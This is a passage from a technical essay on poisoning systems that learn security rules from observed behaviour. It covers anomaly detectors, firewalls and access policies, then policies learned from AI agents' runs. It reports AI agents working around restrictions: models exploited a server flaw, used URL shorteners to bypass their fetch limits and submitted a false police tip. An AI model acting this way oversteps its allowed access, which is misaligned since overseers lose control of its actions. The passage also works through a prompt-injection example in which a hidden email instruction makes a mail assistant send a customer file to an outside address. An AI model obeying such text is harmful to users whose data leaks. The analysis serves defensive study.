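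For the 20 web attacks, the formula predicts that the attacker must send at least 5.5% to 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the attack. Kloft and Laskov simulated one of the most demanding, an attack on a Microsoft web server with a predicted minimum of 15.2%. It failed when the attacker sent 14% of the traffic and succeeded at 16%. With n = 1,000, an attacker at 16% would need to send about 550 of about 3,450 new requests, compared with 180 if nobody else sent any.

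How hard it is for an attacker to supply 15% of the requests depends on the site. On a busy public site it would take a lot of traffic and be easy to notice, but a small company's server may receive only a few dozen requests an hour at night. If the detector keeps only the last thousand requests, the attacker can supply most of them before morning. A detector that keeps several days of requests would force the attacker to maintain the share during business hours as well.

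The calculation assumes that the detector accepts every legitimate request throughout the attack. In reality, as the average moves, some ordinary requests end up more than r away from it. The detector rejects them, they stop pulling the average back, and the attacker's share of the accepted data rises. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a limit α on the share of legitimate points that the detector may reject. Above the limit, it stops learning and returns to a saved safe state. The shift is then at most

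(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α)).

With ν = 0.15 and α = 0.005, this is 0.182 radii, barely more than the 0.176 from the simpler formula. In their tests, a limit of 0.5% was high enough that small amounts of poisoning rarely triggered it. To estimate the rejection rate reliably, they suggest holding back new data, for example for 24 hours, before the detector learns from it.

An administrator who doesn't know which rejected requests are legitimate can only count all rejections, so anyone who sends enough junk requests can keep the detector from learning. This is a less serious problem than a detector that has learned to accept an attack.

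The results also assume a fixed radius. In the journal version, Kloft and Laskov (2012) defend this assumption by noting that people usually set the threshold by hand after looking at the alarms. If a detector adjusted its own radius, attackers could poison it to widen the boundary as well as move it.

### Boiling frogs on a backbone network

An attacker can exploit what a detector learns about variation as well as the average it learns. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) studies a detector for Abilene, a research network that connected 12 sites across the United States. Every five minutes, the detector receives the traffic volume on each of 54 links. Like the PCA (principal component analysis) detector in the water-treatment tests, it learns the main patterns in which its measurements vary together, in this case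 four. It raises an alarm when too much of the measured traffic doesn't fit those patterns.

The attacker wants to flood a victim with traffic sent across the network from one site to another, which would normally leave a large remainder that PCA's patterns don't explain. In the week before the flood, the attacker adds junk traffic along the same route, so traffic there varies more. Because PCA's patterns follow the directions of greatest variation, one of them tilts toward the route, and the flood then resembles normal variation.

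The more effective of two methods added junk traffic only when the route was already busier than average, and added more the busier it was. On clean data, the detector missed 4% of the floods. Increasing traffic on the poisoned links by 4% doubled that rate, and increasing it by 10% raised the rate to 24%. Using more than four patterns didn't protect the detector.

Rubinstein and colleagues then spread the poisoning over several weeks and called the method "boiling frog", after the folktale about a frog in slowly heated water. The detector learns from the previous week's traffic, minus anything it flagged. If the attacker adds slightly more traffic each week, the added traffic resembles what the detector learned from the week before. A 5% increase in volume from week to week gave the attacker a 50% chance of evading detection after three weeks. *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly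 detectors* reports that the slow method needs much less added traffic than a single week of poisoning and takes only moderately longer.

The attacker can also choose how quickly to poison the detector. Nelson's (2010) thesis on the same detector, *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, compared weekly growth rates of 1%, 2%, 5% and 15%. The two faster rates sharply increased the share of missed attacks within a few weeks. The two slower rates took many weeks to have the same effect but were harder to notice.

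### A detector built on medians

PCA is easy to poison because it measures variation by variance. Variance squares each reading's distance from the average, so a few extreme readings can dominate the result. The defense in *ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) instead uses the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the readings from their median.

The readings 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 have a variance of 2 and a median absolute deviation of 1. If an attacker changes the 12 to 40, the variance rises to about 150, but the median stays at 10 and the median absolute deviation at 1. ANTIDOTE looks for patterns that have a large median absolute deviation, so a burst of junk traffic has little influence on which patterns it finds.

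ANTIDOTE also needs a new alarm threshold. The original threshold assumes that the unexplained remainders follow a bell curve, whereas the new one assumes a distribution in which large remainders are more common. According to Nelson, the old threshold would have flagged too much normal traffic if used with the new patterns.

Without poisoning, the two detectors performed about equally well. When the attacker added 10% to the traffic, the original detector's trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms became much worse, while ANTIDOTE's worsened only slightly. ANTIDOTE kept this advantage on nearly all of the 144 routes through the network. With moderate amounts of junk traffic, the original detector did little better than random guessing. Poisoning also raises false alarms, and Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019) report in *Integrity Attack Case Study* that ANTIDOTE produces significantly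 fewer of them under attack.

A median ignores extreme values only when they are a minority. If the attacker in the example also changed the 10 and the 11 to 40, the median would be 40. The method that added junk only at busy times left many readings untouched, which helps a median-based defense. An attacker who adds traffic day and night could shift most of the readings, and that traffic would probably be as hard for a median-based defense to remove as the attack that occurred in every slice was for the voting method.

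### Industrial control systems

*Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) seemed to strengthen the case for more robust detectors. It describes an attempt to poison an autoencoder that monitors the sensors of an industrial plant. Like the autoencoders in the earlier tests, this one raises an alarm when it reconstructs the readings badly. The attacker controls one sensor and can make it report, for example, a low water level while the tank overflows. Operators retrain the network regularly, but only on data that raised no alarm.

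One of their two poisoning methods is simple enough to do by hand:

1. Start from a normal signal and move it halfway toward the planned false signal.
2. If the result would raise an alarm, take a smaller step.
3. Otherwise, submit it, let the detector retrain on it, and take the next step from there.
4. Stop when the detector accepts the planned attack.

The other method chooses each false signal by calculating how it would change the network's weights. Both methods worked on artificial wave signals, though only for some kinds and sizes of attack. On the SWaT water-treatment recordings, the autoencoder resisted poisoning for all ten attacks tested. Kravchik and Shabtai concluded that such detectors were more robust than neural networks that classify images or malware.

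Their extended study with Demetrio and Biggio, published in 2022, largely reversed this finding. The step-by-step method hid all seven SWaT attacks tested from a detector that processed two consecutive readings at a time. It needed between one and 11 poisoning samples, each a stretch of false readings covering at least one cycle of the signal. When the detector processed 10, 20 or 30 readings at a time, the method still hid six of the seven. It failed on an attack in which the reported water level fell slowly, but hid that one too when the alarm threshold was less strict.

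The difference may come from how the researchers reconstructed the attacks. During an attack, the SWaT recordings contain only the false readings, not the true water level. In 2020, Kravchik and Shabtai therefore had to work backward from the false readings to find a starting point for the poison. In 2022, the researchers applied the same falsifications to recordings of normal operation, so they knew both the true and the false readings. A real attacker who controls the sensor would also know the true level, which makes the later result more relevant.

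They also poisoned a simulated chemical plant, which is harder because the plant's controllers open and close valves in response to false readings. Carelessly chosen poison can shut the plant down before the detector has learned anything. The researchers trained one model to predict the plant's reaction and another to predict shutdowns, and injected poison only when a shutdown seemed unlikely. All four planned attacks then succeeded, after 4 to 11 poisoning samples. Three caused no alarms, and the fourth caused alarms just before the shutdown, too late for anyone to act.

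These attackers had advantages that an intruder may lack. They knew the detector's design and retraining schedule, and the detector modeled only the three or four signals relevant to each attack, out of 51 in the SWaT data. When the researchers prepared poison for an autoencoder and used it on a network of a different design, the attack remained detectable in all 70 settings they tried, although the alarm signal weakened.

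Three changes made poisoning harder:

- A stricter threshold stopped some attacks and made others need more samples. On SWaT, the threshold could be as low as a quarter of the default without causing false alarms.
- Looking at longer sequences had a similar effect and lowered the detection score on unpoisoned data by 2% to 4%.
- Running two detectors at once, one for short sequences and one for long ones, forced the attacker to mislead both. In a test on artificial signals, the attacker needed eight samples to poison the short one alone and five for the long one, but 62 for the pair.

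The attacker can overcome all three with enough time, at least on artificial signals. But normal drift gradually undoes the poison, and a long campaign gives operators more chances to notice something odd.

### Denials that become allow rules

Access policies also need updating when software changes, and administrators usually learn this from a denial. After an update, a program tries something new, the policy blocks it, and the administrator reads the log and adds an allow rule or lets a tool write one. An intruder can exploit this procedure, because each of the intruder's blocked attempts also becomes a candidate for an allow rule.

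Suppose the web shop learned its policy during two clean weeks, and the policy allows the server to read and write anything in the uploads folder. An intruder can then upload help.php and run it, but the policy blocks the script from starting a shell, reading the backup passwords or connecting to the outside address. If the intruder tries to start the shell on the day the shop installs a new photo tool, the denial appears in the log among those caused by the tool. Customers are complaining about broken uploads, so the administrator may well approve all the denials. A few weeks later the intruder tries to read the backup passwords, and after another update, to connect to the outside address. If the administrator approves those denials too, the policy ends up nearly the same as the one learned during the intrusion on day 5 in the original example.

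This is in one way easier than poisoning a detector. A detector learns from what it accepts, so the attacker has to stay within its boundary and move it in small steps. A policy updated this way is built from the actions it refused, so a proposed action can be any distance from the existing rules. Unless a person reads the log, the attacker has no reason to spread out the three actions. The script could try them all in one night, and a tool that converts denials automatically would permit them by morning.

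A limit on rejections, like the one Kloft and Laskov recommend, would not help much here, since an ordinary update causes far more than three denials. The person reading the log does have an advantage over the administrator who learned a policy from an intruder's activity, because the blocked action has not yet happened and the log entry shows exactly what the program tried to do.

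## Screening learned rules before enforcement and withdrawing them later

Administrators can check each rule in an access policy before enforcement begins, and they can repair the policy later if they find out that an intruder was active during learning. In the web shop's policy, for example, they can find the line that lets the server start a shell and delete it. Most statistical detectors have no such line, because an attack in their training data shifts many numbers a little instead of adding one entry.

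### Minimum counts and independent sources

Systrace learns a rule from a single observation, and an intruder can easily reach a minimum number of occurrences. A stricter generator could accept only actions that occurred on several days or several machines. Suppose the shop runs four identical web servers and learns one policy from all of them over 14 days. One filter accepts actions that occurred on at least three days, and another accepts those that occurred on at least two servers.

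| Recorded action | Days | Servers | At least 3 days | At least 2 servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the shop's pages | 14 | 4 | Accepted | Accepted |
| Monthly backup job connects to the backup machine | 1 | 1 | Dropped | Dropped |
| Nightly sales report starts | 14 | 1 | Accepted | Dropped |
| Intruder starts a shell once | 1 | 1 | Dropped | Dropped |
| Backdoor contacts its operator every night from day 5 | 10 | 1 | Accepted | Dropped |
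| Worm reaches all servers on day 5 and runs daily | 10 | 4 | Accepted | Accepted |

Both filters stop the intruder who came once. They also drop the backup job, which has the same counts as the intruder's shell, and the shop may not notice that backups are blocked until it needs to restore data. Learning for three months would get the backup job past the three-day filter, but it would also give an intruder more time to pass. The backdoor passes that filter for the same reason a resident intruder survives voting among time slices. The filter that counts servers catches the backdoor but also drops the sales report. The worm passes both filters.

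Several web application firewalls, which filter requests to a website, have built-in checks on the traffic they learn from. Check Point's *Configure Contextual Machine Learning for Best Accuracy* explains how an administrator lists trusted sources. The firewall learns benign behavior from these sources only after at least three have produced similar traffic, so that no single source becomes a "malicious source of truth". The administrator can lower this number, but Check Point advises against it.

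F5's *Changing How a Security Policy is Built* describes a firewall that learns from all traffic but requires more evidence from untrusted addresses. By default, one session from a trusted address is enough to change the policy. A page or form field used from untrusted addresses must appear in enough sessions, from enough addresses, over a period of time before the firewall accepts it. In one F5 walkthrough, the setting for untrusted traffic starts at ten different sources, and the reader lowers it to one to speed up the demonstration. F5 warns against trusting every address except in a test environment, because the firewall would then treat all violations as false positives and stop checking for them.

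Some firewalls can learn only from trusted addresses. VMware and the anomaly detector described in Fortinet's *ML Based Anomaly Detection* offer this option, and F5's *Transparent Policy* calls it "very wise" for an application exposed to the internet. It keeps the firewall from learning strangers' attacks, but staff don't use an online shop the way customers do, so a firewall that learns only from staff may later block customers. An infected office computer also counts as trusted, and under F5's default settings the firewall can learn its behavior from a single session.

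Counting addresses works only if different addresses belong to different people. An attacker who controls many hijacked machines can easily supply ten addresses. Check Point recommends identifying sources by login token instead. An attacker should find it harder to get many tokens if the site restricts who can open an account.

By default, NetScaler's firewall requires only one session to learn a rule and sets the minimum share of sessions at zero, so these thresholds screen out almost nothing. Older versions required 10 sessions and 10%, according to Citrix's *How to Configure Learning Parameters on the Application Firewall*. The firewall only suggests rules, which a person then deploys, modifies or skips, so under the defaults that person is the main filter. They may have up to 2,000 suggestions to review for each of ten kinds of check.

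### Prohibitions that learning cannot override

If the shop decides in advance that the web server may never read `/etc/backup`, the system won't learn a rule allowing it, even if the intruder reads the password file there every day. This ban must override learned rules, and grsecurity's "protected" folders don't work that way.

Debian's copy of *learn_config*, the settings file that guides grsecurity's learning, lists `/etc` and `/usr` among the protected folders. A process that modifies something in a protected folder during learning gets its own set of rules, so the permission does not spread to everything else the same user runs. For especially sensitive files, a stronger setting hides the file from all processes except those that accessed it directly. Both settings limit which processes share a permission, but neither prevents a permission from being learned. If an intruder's shell read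 the backup passwords directly during learning, it would keep its access to them even under the stronger setting.

Grsecurity applies its real prohibitions when the administrator tries to enable the finished policy. Its tool analyzes the policy and refuses if it finds certain dangerous permissions. *Gradm policy errors/ warnings* (GBit, 2013), a post on the grsecurity forum, shows one such refusal. The learned policy let root write to `/sys`, a folder through which a process can change kernel settings.

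Spengler replied that learning should never produce this, then realized he had added the check without adding `/sys` to the protected folders. After GBit followed his advice, the policy still allowed writing to the files under `/sys` that control the processor's speed. The check forbids default write access to `/sys` for everything root runs, but still allows it for a particular program. If an intruder used such a program to change a file there during learning, the resulting rule might therefore pass the check.

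Writing prohibitions that don't block legitimate work is also hard. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati (2026), in *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control*, tested prohibitions against five public policies that grant access according to people's roles and other attributes. One of the researchers turned written restrictions of the form "only X may do Y" into 23 prohibitions, and 16 of these blocked access that the policies' formal rules granted. Three language models did little better, with 63 of 109 prohibitions wrong. Usually, the restriction applied to one section of the document, while a rule elsewhere granted the same access to someone else. Enforced unchecked, these prohibitions would have withheld between 16% and 78% of everything the policies granted, depending on which person or model wrote them.

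Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati avoid this by keeping only the prohibitions that don't conflict with any request the policy grants. This works if the policy is correct. But if the policy was learned during an intrusion, a ban on reading the backup passwords conflicts with the rule learned from the intruder, so the ban would be discarded. An administrator would do better to investigate the events behind the learned rule whenever there is a conflict.

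Even a correct list has no effect on requests it does not include. The shop could have banned shells and protected its backup passwords, but it would probably not have thought to ban the address 203.0.113.7.

### Reading the policy

A person can notice that a web server has no reason to access backup passwords, which cannot be learned from counts alone. Brindle objected that close inspection is very difficult on a complex system, and some evidence suggests that reviewers do struggle. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, asked 41 people, including software engineers and graduate students, to audit AWS policies.

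In the first task, the policy contained several narrow statements and one broad statement that allowed access to all of the storage. Only 61% of participants listed everything the policy allowed. In the second task, they compared two versions of a policy that were written differently but permitted the same access. Only 44% recognized that the new version added no access, and only 39% recognized that it removed none.

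The participants were volunteers with moderate AWS experience who spent two or three minutes on each task, so a professional with more time might do better. However, the participants knew they were looking for problems, and a learned policy for a whole machine can run to thousands of lines (GBit's had more than 6,000).

Vatsa and colleagues also built a tool that calculates which requests a policy allows and displays them as a short pattern. With it, the three scores rose to 100%, 95% and 93%. Participants always used the tool second, on the same policies, so practice may explain part of the gain. The researchers estimate that practice alone would have raised the scores to at most about 80%, 72% and 70%.

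Such a tool would show the shop's administrator that the server may connect to 203.0.113.7, but not who owns the address. Neither task tested whether people can tell an intruder's rule from a legitimate one, which is probably harder than working out what a policy allows.

Vendors' advice can lead reviewers back to counting requests. F5's *WAF Policy Builder* recommends that they consider accepting a suggestion when many valid requests from many addresses support it. The reviewer also sees a rating of how serious the violations were. Someone with hundreds of suggestions to review will probably rely on these two measures, and a widespread worm scores high on the first because its requests come from many addresses.

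### Asking about each new action

Provos's Systrace pauses a program when it makes a system call that no rule covers and asks the user what to do. The user can decide about that one call or add a rule that also covers later ones. Because the program waits, the user can refuse an action before it has any effect, which someone reading a log later cannot do. The user also knows what they were just doing, which makes a request to start a shell easier to judge if they have only opened a photo.

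The method needs someone who understands system calls to be at the screen for as long as the program keeps doing new things. Programs at monkey.org averaged 71 different calls each, so building all 250 policies from questions alone would have taken nearly 18,000 answers, even at one question per call. Someone answering that many questions would presumably stop reading them carefully.

Systrace uses ready-made templates and a training run to cover ordinary calls, so it asks the user only about the rest. But if the intruder's shell ran during the training run, a rule already permits it, and Systrace never asks about it. On a server, a question also delays a customer's request until someone answers. Administrators can therefore turn the questions off once a policy is final, and Systrace then denies and logs any call that the rules don't cover.

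### Comparing rules with what the program needs

Brindle argued that only source code analysis shows everything a program might do. Comparing learned rules with the code and documentation can also reveal rules the program shouldn't need. If neither the shop's code nor its documentation mentions `/etc/backup`, the rule for the password file is suspicious no matter how many days of observations support it.

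In *SPOKE*, Wang, Azab and colleagues (2017) made a similar comparison for Android's access policy, using functional tests instead of source code. They collected 12,491 access patterns from 665 tests written by Samsung's Android team and found 320 rules that none of these patterns justified. Those rules allowed 210 kinds of access that seemed too broad, one of which was related to a well-known vulnerability in Android's media library. Policy engineers confirmed the findings.

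The comparison would flag an intruder's rule in the same way it flagged the 320 rules, which were not evidence of intruders. It would also flag legitimate rules for functions that no test covers, so someone still has to read the flagged rules, though there are far fewer of these than there are rules in the whole policy.

Some rules learned from intruders would pass this comparison. Many programming languages have functions that start other programs through a shell. If the shop's code starts the photo resizer that way, the rule for `/bin/sh` looks justified. Comparing the tampered mail program with its published source code would expose the connection to the stranger's server, unless the attacker had also altered the source code.

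A comparison can also start from access patterns that engineers already understand. *EASEAndroid*, by Wang, Enck and colleagues, used an existing policy and a small set of known patterns to sort 1.3 million audit logs from real Android devices. It learned 2,518 new patterns, generated 331 rules and found eight categories of attack, two of them new attacks on the access control system itself. A tool that turned every log entry into an allow rule would have permitted these attacks.

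### Withdrawing rules after an intrusion comes to light

Some intruders will pass all these checks. When the shop discovers one, it has to find the rules that came from the intruder's actions, but the statements in a Systrace policy have no dates or sources. The generator would need to store the events that produced each rule, with the time of each event, the process that acted, and the request or user that caused it.

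Suppose the single-server shop from the original example kept such a record. On day 30, the administrator finds help.php, and an investigation shows that the intruder first got in on day 5. The table compares two ways of cleaning the policy. The first withdraws every rule whose earliest event falls on day 5 or later, and the second examines all the events behind each rule.

| Learned rule | Legitimate events | Intruder's events | By date alone | By all events |
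|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read /etc/web/site.conf | Day 1 | Day 5 | Keep | Keep |
| Read /etc/backup/passwords.conf | None | Day 5 | Withdraw | Withdraw |
| Start /bin/sh | None | Day 5 | Withdraw | Withdraw |
| Connect to 203.0.113.7 | None | Day 5 | Withdraw | Withdraw |
| Connect to the certificate service | Day 9 | None | Withdraw | Keep |
| Read /srv/www/reports/orders.csv | Day 10 | Day 5 | Withdraw | Keep after checking |
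| Write any file in /srv/www/uploads | Days 1 to 14 | Day 5 | Keep | Keep, but narrow |

Withdrawing rules by date removes those that only the intruder needed, and nobody has to decide which events were hostile. However, it also blocks the renewal of the site's certificate and the accountant's monthly download of the order list. The intruder copied that list five days before the accountant first opened it, so a generator that stored only the event that created the rule would have a record of the intruder's access but not the accountant's. With both events on record, the administrator can call the accountant, confirm the download and keep the rule.

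The shop should keep the uploads rule because customers upload photos, but the rule also allowed the intruder to save help.php. The shop should limit the rule to image files and block the server from running anything in that folder.

Withdrawing rules by date fails if the date is wrong. If the investigators put the break-in at day 8, every rule from day 5 stays in force. If the intruder was already there on day 1, no date separates clean rules from contaminated ones, and the shop has to repeat the learning period on a clean machine. Judging rules by the events that produced them requires knowing who caused each event. That is easy here because help.php started the shell, but if an intruder takes over the server process, the intruder's actions look like the server's own.

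Running the generator again on the same log restores every withdrawn rule, so the shop must first delete the intruder's events or mark them for the generator to skip. Spengler (2005), in *Questions about full learning / feature wish for learn_config*, explains that grsecurity's full learning creates an entirely new policy without reading the current one. Rules that an administrator deleted can therefore come back, and prohibitions added by hand disappear. Keeping the deletions and prohibitions in a separate file and applying them after every run avoids this.

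Commercial firewalls differ in how much they support screening and withdrawing learned rules. NetScaler's "Remove All Learned Data" button deletes only suggestions that nobody has reviewed yet, so a rule learned from an intruder stays in force if someone has already deployed it. The firewall may also learn a skipped suggestion again. In F5's firewall, switching learning off deletes all suggestions but leaves the policy unchanged.

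The firewall in Alert Logic's *Learning* comes closer to what the shop needs. It builds a trial policy after roughly every 10,000 requests and reports what changed since the last one, so an administrator can find the batch in which a rule first appeared. The administrator can then delete selected learning data and have the firewall reanalyze the rest. But a batch may still contain a few of the intruder's requests among thousands from customers.

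Fortinet's detector, which learns statistical patterns, has a cruder remedy. Restarting its learning discards everything it learned about the site, including what it learned from customers.

After the shop withdraws the intruder's rules, it should log any attempt to use them. If the log shows a denied attempt to start the shell on day 31, the administrator knows that somebody still has a way in.

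## Access policies learned from agent runs that read injected text

The shop's administrator can trace the intruder's rules to help.php because that file does not belong on the server. An AI agent on an uncompromised machine can follow instructions injected into an email without leaving any such file, and the harmful tool call comes from the same process and account as the agent's other calls.

The recorded calls may also be ones that a mail assistant makes every day. A policy generator that looks only at the calls can't detect that a stranger asked for them, although a person who reads the whole run, including the messages, can.

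Learning access policies is attractive for agents because their tools accept so many different inputs. Abaev and colleagues cite earlier work in which strict, handwritten rules on tool inputs brought the success rate of attacks close to zero. But nobody can list every destination that a travel assistant might look up, so their system, AgentGuardian, derives the rules from recorded runs.

### How AgentGuardian turns runs into rules

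During a staging phase, users work with the agent as usual while AgentGuardian logs what goes into and comes out of its language model, including the model's stated reasoning. It then writes a separate policy for each tool:

1. It draws a graph of the order in which the agent used its tools. The graph has an edge from tool A to tool B if B directly followed A in at least one run.
2. It converts each tool call into 150 numbers. Six are measurements, such as the time of day and the length of the text the model processed. The rest represent the model's reasoning, the tool, its input and the result. Calls with similar numbers form a group.
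3. For each group, it takes the range of each measurement and looks for beginnings and endings that the inputs share, which become text patterns.
4. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, merges these patterns into a smaller set that must still cover all the legitimate inputs.

During enforcement, a call passes if

The path to the tool is in the graph, and there is a group whose pattern the input fits and whose ranges contain the measurements.

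Otherwise AgentGuardian raises an alert and tells the model about the violation. In critical cases it can stop the agent.

The graph has the same weakness as Systrace's rules, since a single run is enough to create an edge. However, recording more runs can also remove permissions by narrowing the text patterns, whereas in Systrace it can only add them. The pattern for the tool that writes files accepted any text after 10 runs but was much narrower after 60. Administrators therefore have a good reason to record many runs, although each run that reads mail or web pages is another opportunity for injected text to enter the record.

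Abaev and colleagues assume that "no misleading activity occurs" during staging. To support this assumption, they suggest guarding against rare or abnormal inputs with a minimum frequency and manual review by IT staff, but they give no value for the minimum. They expect injected text after staging, such as a file named project_summary.pdf with a hidden instruction to find and leak confidential documents. If the agent opened that file during staging and obeyed, the leak would become part of its normal behavior.

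### What the evaluation tested

Abaev and colleagues tested AgentGuardian on two applications, one that researches a topic and mails a summary to an address the user provides, and one that diagnoses computer problems. For each application they generated 100 ordinary requests and used 60 for staging and 40 for testing. They also added 10 requests per application that the policy should stop.

AgentGuardian caught 18 of the 20 violations and rejected 8 of the 80 ordinary requests. Half of the rejected requests had unusually long inputs or processing times, even though the researchers allowed values up to twice the learned limit.

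No test contaminated the staging phase, and the violations tested were unlike an injected email. The published samples include the malformed address "gracewilson@@mail" and a complaint about a slow computer that ends with a command to run. In both, the bad text is in the request itself, not in something the agent read during the task. The ordinary samples include addresses at company.com, gmail.com and med.com. A pattern that covers all three probably accepts almost any well-formed address, including an attacker's.

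The research application also searches the web, so the agent may read pages written by strangers even when researchers write every request. The assumption of a clean staging phase therefore has to cover those pages too.

Clean data can also produce very broad rules. Abaev and colleagues print a policy for a research agent's file-reading tool and describe it as limiting the agent to .txt files in the folders Cars and AI. Its pattern is

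`\./(Cars/[^\s]*|AI/ai\-[^\s]*\-2025|[^\s]*)\.txt`

The vertical bars separate three alternatives. The first two name the folders, but the third, `[^\s]*`, matches any text without spaces. The pattern therefore seems to match every .txt path that begins with `./` and has no spaces, including `./../private/keys.txt`, which leads out of the agent's working folder. An attacker would not need to contaminate anything to reach such a file.

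### One injected mail among sixty runs

Suppose a company wants to learn a policy for a mail assistant with tools for listing mail, reading mail, reading files, sending mail and deleting mail. The company records 60 runs. In 45 of them, a user asks for a summary of new mail, which the assistant sends to that user. In the other 15, a user asks the assistant to send a project report to a colleague, and each report is a different text file.

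At 21:40, during one of the summary runs, the assistant reads a message with a hidden instruction to send `./finance/customers.txt` to archive@mailstore.example. It reads the file, emails it to that address, and then sends the user the summary as usual.

The table compares the policy from clean staging with two possible results of the injected run, one where the generator keeps the injected calls as separate patterns and one where it merges them with the ordinary calls. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model processes.

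| Part of the policy | Clean staging | Injected calls kept separate | Injected calls merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge from reading mail to reading files | Absent | Present | Present |
| Edge from sending mail to sending mail | Absent | Present | Present |
| Edge from reading files to sending mail | Present | Present | Present |
| Files it may read | .txt files in ./reports | Also ./finance/customers.txt | Any .txt file |
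| Permitted recipients | Company addresses | Also archive@mailstore.example | Any address |
| Hours for reading files | 09:00 to 17:30 | 09:00 to 21:40 | 09:00 to 21:40 |
| Longest model input when sending mail | 6,000 tokens | 14,000 tokens | 14,000 tokens |

The last limit rises because the customer list was in the model's context when it sent the mail. After enforcement begins, the attacker sends the assistant more mails containing injected text.

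| What the new mail asks for | Clean staging | Injected calls kept separate | Injected calls merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the updated customer list to the same address | Blocked | Passes | Passes |
| Send the text of the user's other mails to the same address | Blocked | Passes | Passes |
| Send ./finance/salaries.txt to the same address | Blocked | Blocked | Passes |
| Send the customer list to a new outside address | Blocked | Blocked | Passes |
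| Delete the user's mail | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

The permitted recipient is probably more useful to the attacker than the file. The assistant often reads mail and then sends mail, so the clean graph already allows that order, and only the recipient pattern protected the user's other messages. A pattern for the mail body would not help, because patterns for free text can't reliably separate harmless instructions from hostile ones, as Abaev and colleagues acknowledge. The attacker still has to get the assistant to obey again. The same wording worked once, but a newer model might refuse.

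The tables assume that all of a tool's patterns share one set of limits, as in the printed policy, but the paper's formula gives each group of calls its own ranges. If the file-reading call were alone in its group, the policy would let the attacker read the file only at 21:40 each day. A second injected mail, read at 10:00, would widen the permitted period to nearly twelve hours.

### Whether a minimum frequency would have removed it

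Suppose the company accepts only what occurred in at least two runs. The new edges occurred once, so the generator drops them. This stops the assistant from reading a file right after reading mail, but not from sending mail to the attacker's address.

Counting inputs is harder. If the generator counts exact file names, the threshold would remove the customer list, which occurred once, but also the 15 project reports, which occurred once each. If it counts groups instead, the threshold removes injected calls that form their own groups. It keeps any that the generator has merged with ordinary calls, because those belong to large groups.

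Merging also makes manual review harder, because nothing in a pattern that accepts any address suggests that an attack produced it. If the policy listed archive@mailstore.example instead, a reviewer could at least ask who owns that address.

A single email can also pass a higher threshold on the number of runs, because it stays in the inbox. If a user asks every day for a summary of the past week's mail, the assistant may read the same hidden instruction on seven days and obey it each time. A research agent could likewise read and obey an instruction on a popular web page in several runs. Counting the different messages or pages that preceded an action would be better than counting runs, although an attacker can send several messages.

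A generator could check recipients better by looking up where each address first appeared, because AgentGuardian logs the model's inputs, including the results of earlier tool calls. An address from the user's request is more trustworthy than one that appeared only in the body of a message. A person would still have to judge addresses found only in messages, because some are legitimate, for example when a customer asks the company to copy in an accountant.

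### Allowlists from coding agents' transcripts

Coding agents that run commands on a programmer's machine usually ask for permission first, and answering gets tedious. Several tools now read transcripts of past sessions and suggest commands to allow without asking. According to danielart, Anthropic added one, /fewer-permission-prompts, to its coding agent Claude Code in April 2026.

Classmethod's *I tried having Claude Code organize the commands I always manually approve* describes how Claude Code scans up to 50 recent sessions and counts the commands and tool calls in them. It drops anything that isn't read-only or that would allow arbitrary code to run, then presents up to 20 items that occurred at least three times. It adds the chosen items to the current project's settings.

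These filters are stricter than anything in AgentGuardian's published procedure. A read-only command can't delete files, so an attacker gains less by getting one onto the list. But the scan covers sessions from all the user's projects, so a command that an agent ran because of injected text in one project could end up on another project's list. The threshold also seems to count occurrences, not sessions, in which case a command repeated three times in one session would meet it.

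Other tools start from riskier records. axiomantic's *permissions-from-transcripts* builds its proposal from "YOLO" sessions, in which the agent runs commands without asking. Nobody approved the unfamiliar commands, as a user would in an ordinary session, so the review of the proposal may be the first time anyone looks at them. The tool sorts the commands by safety category to help the reviewer. ArjenSchwarz's *Permission Analyzer* can also generate allow and deny rules from session logs, a feature intended partly for people who are about to let the agent work autonomously, when fewer people will be watching what the rules permit.

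skills.sh's *Security Audit* (2026) identifies the contamination risk directly. It examined a similar tool and rated it medium risk, because commands crafted to get past its classification in an earlier session could be recommended for the allowlist and then run without approval. The tool does refuse commands such as `sudo` and `rm` and asks the user to confirm any changes. The audit's point is a warning about what could happen, not the result of an attack on the tool.

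Permission rules protect against some injected text. The Claude Code program enforces them, and Anthropic notes in its documentation that instructions to the model can't change what the program allows. Text on a hostile web page therefore can't override a rule. For the same reason, a bad allow rule still applies when the model is following injected instructions.

### Misbehavior without an attacker

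An agent can also add unwanted actions to its learning record without being attacked. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described cases in which its Claude models acted wrongly on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. The models submitted a sensitive form, exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, and got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. They also used URL shorteners, which replace long web addresses with short ones, to get around limits in their own page-fetching tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

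Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police site. Its task was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic describes most of the behaviors in its report as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given.

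A policy learned from such a run would permit the workaround, even though Provos's two conditions can both hold, because the program contains no malicious code and the pages it reads are harmless. The run isn't contaminated in the strict sense either, since there was no attack. If the agent used a URL shortener to reach a forbidden page, for example, the generator might add the shortener's address to the permitted sites. Unless the enforcement also checks the final address, that one rule would let the agent reach any site on the internet, because the shortener can forward to any of them.

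A frequency threshold may work worse against these workarounds than against the injected mail. An agent that works around an obstacle once is likely to do the same whenever it meets that obstacle again, so the workaround can easily occur in enough runs to count as normal.

Abaev and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem. When they replaced the agents' model, GPT-4.1, with the smaller GPT-4o mini, the number of ordinary requests that went wrong rose from 4 to 24 in the research application and from 2 to 13 in the support application. They report that smaller models' planning errors got into the traces and led to worse policies and less accurate detection.

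### Writing the policy before the agent reads anything

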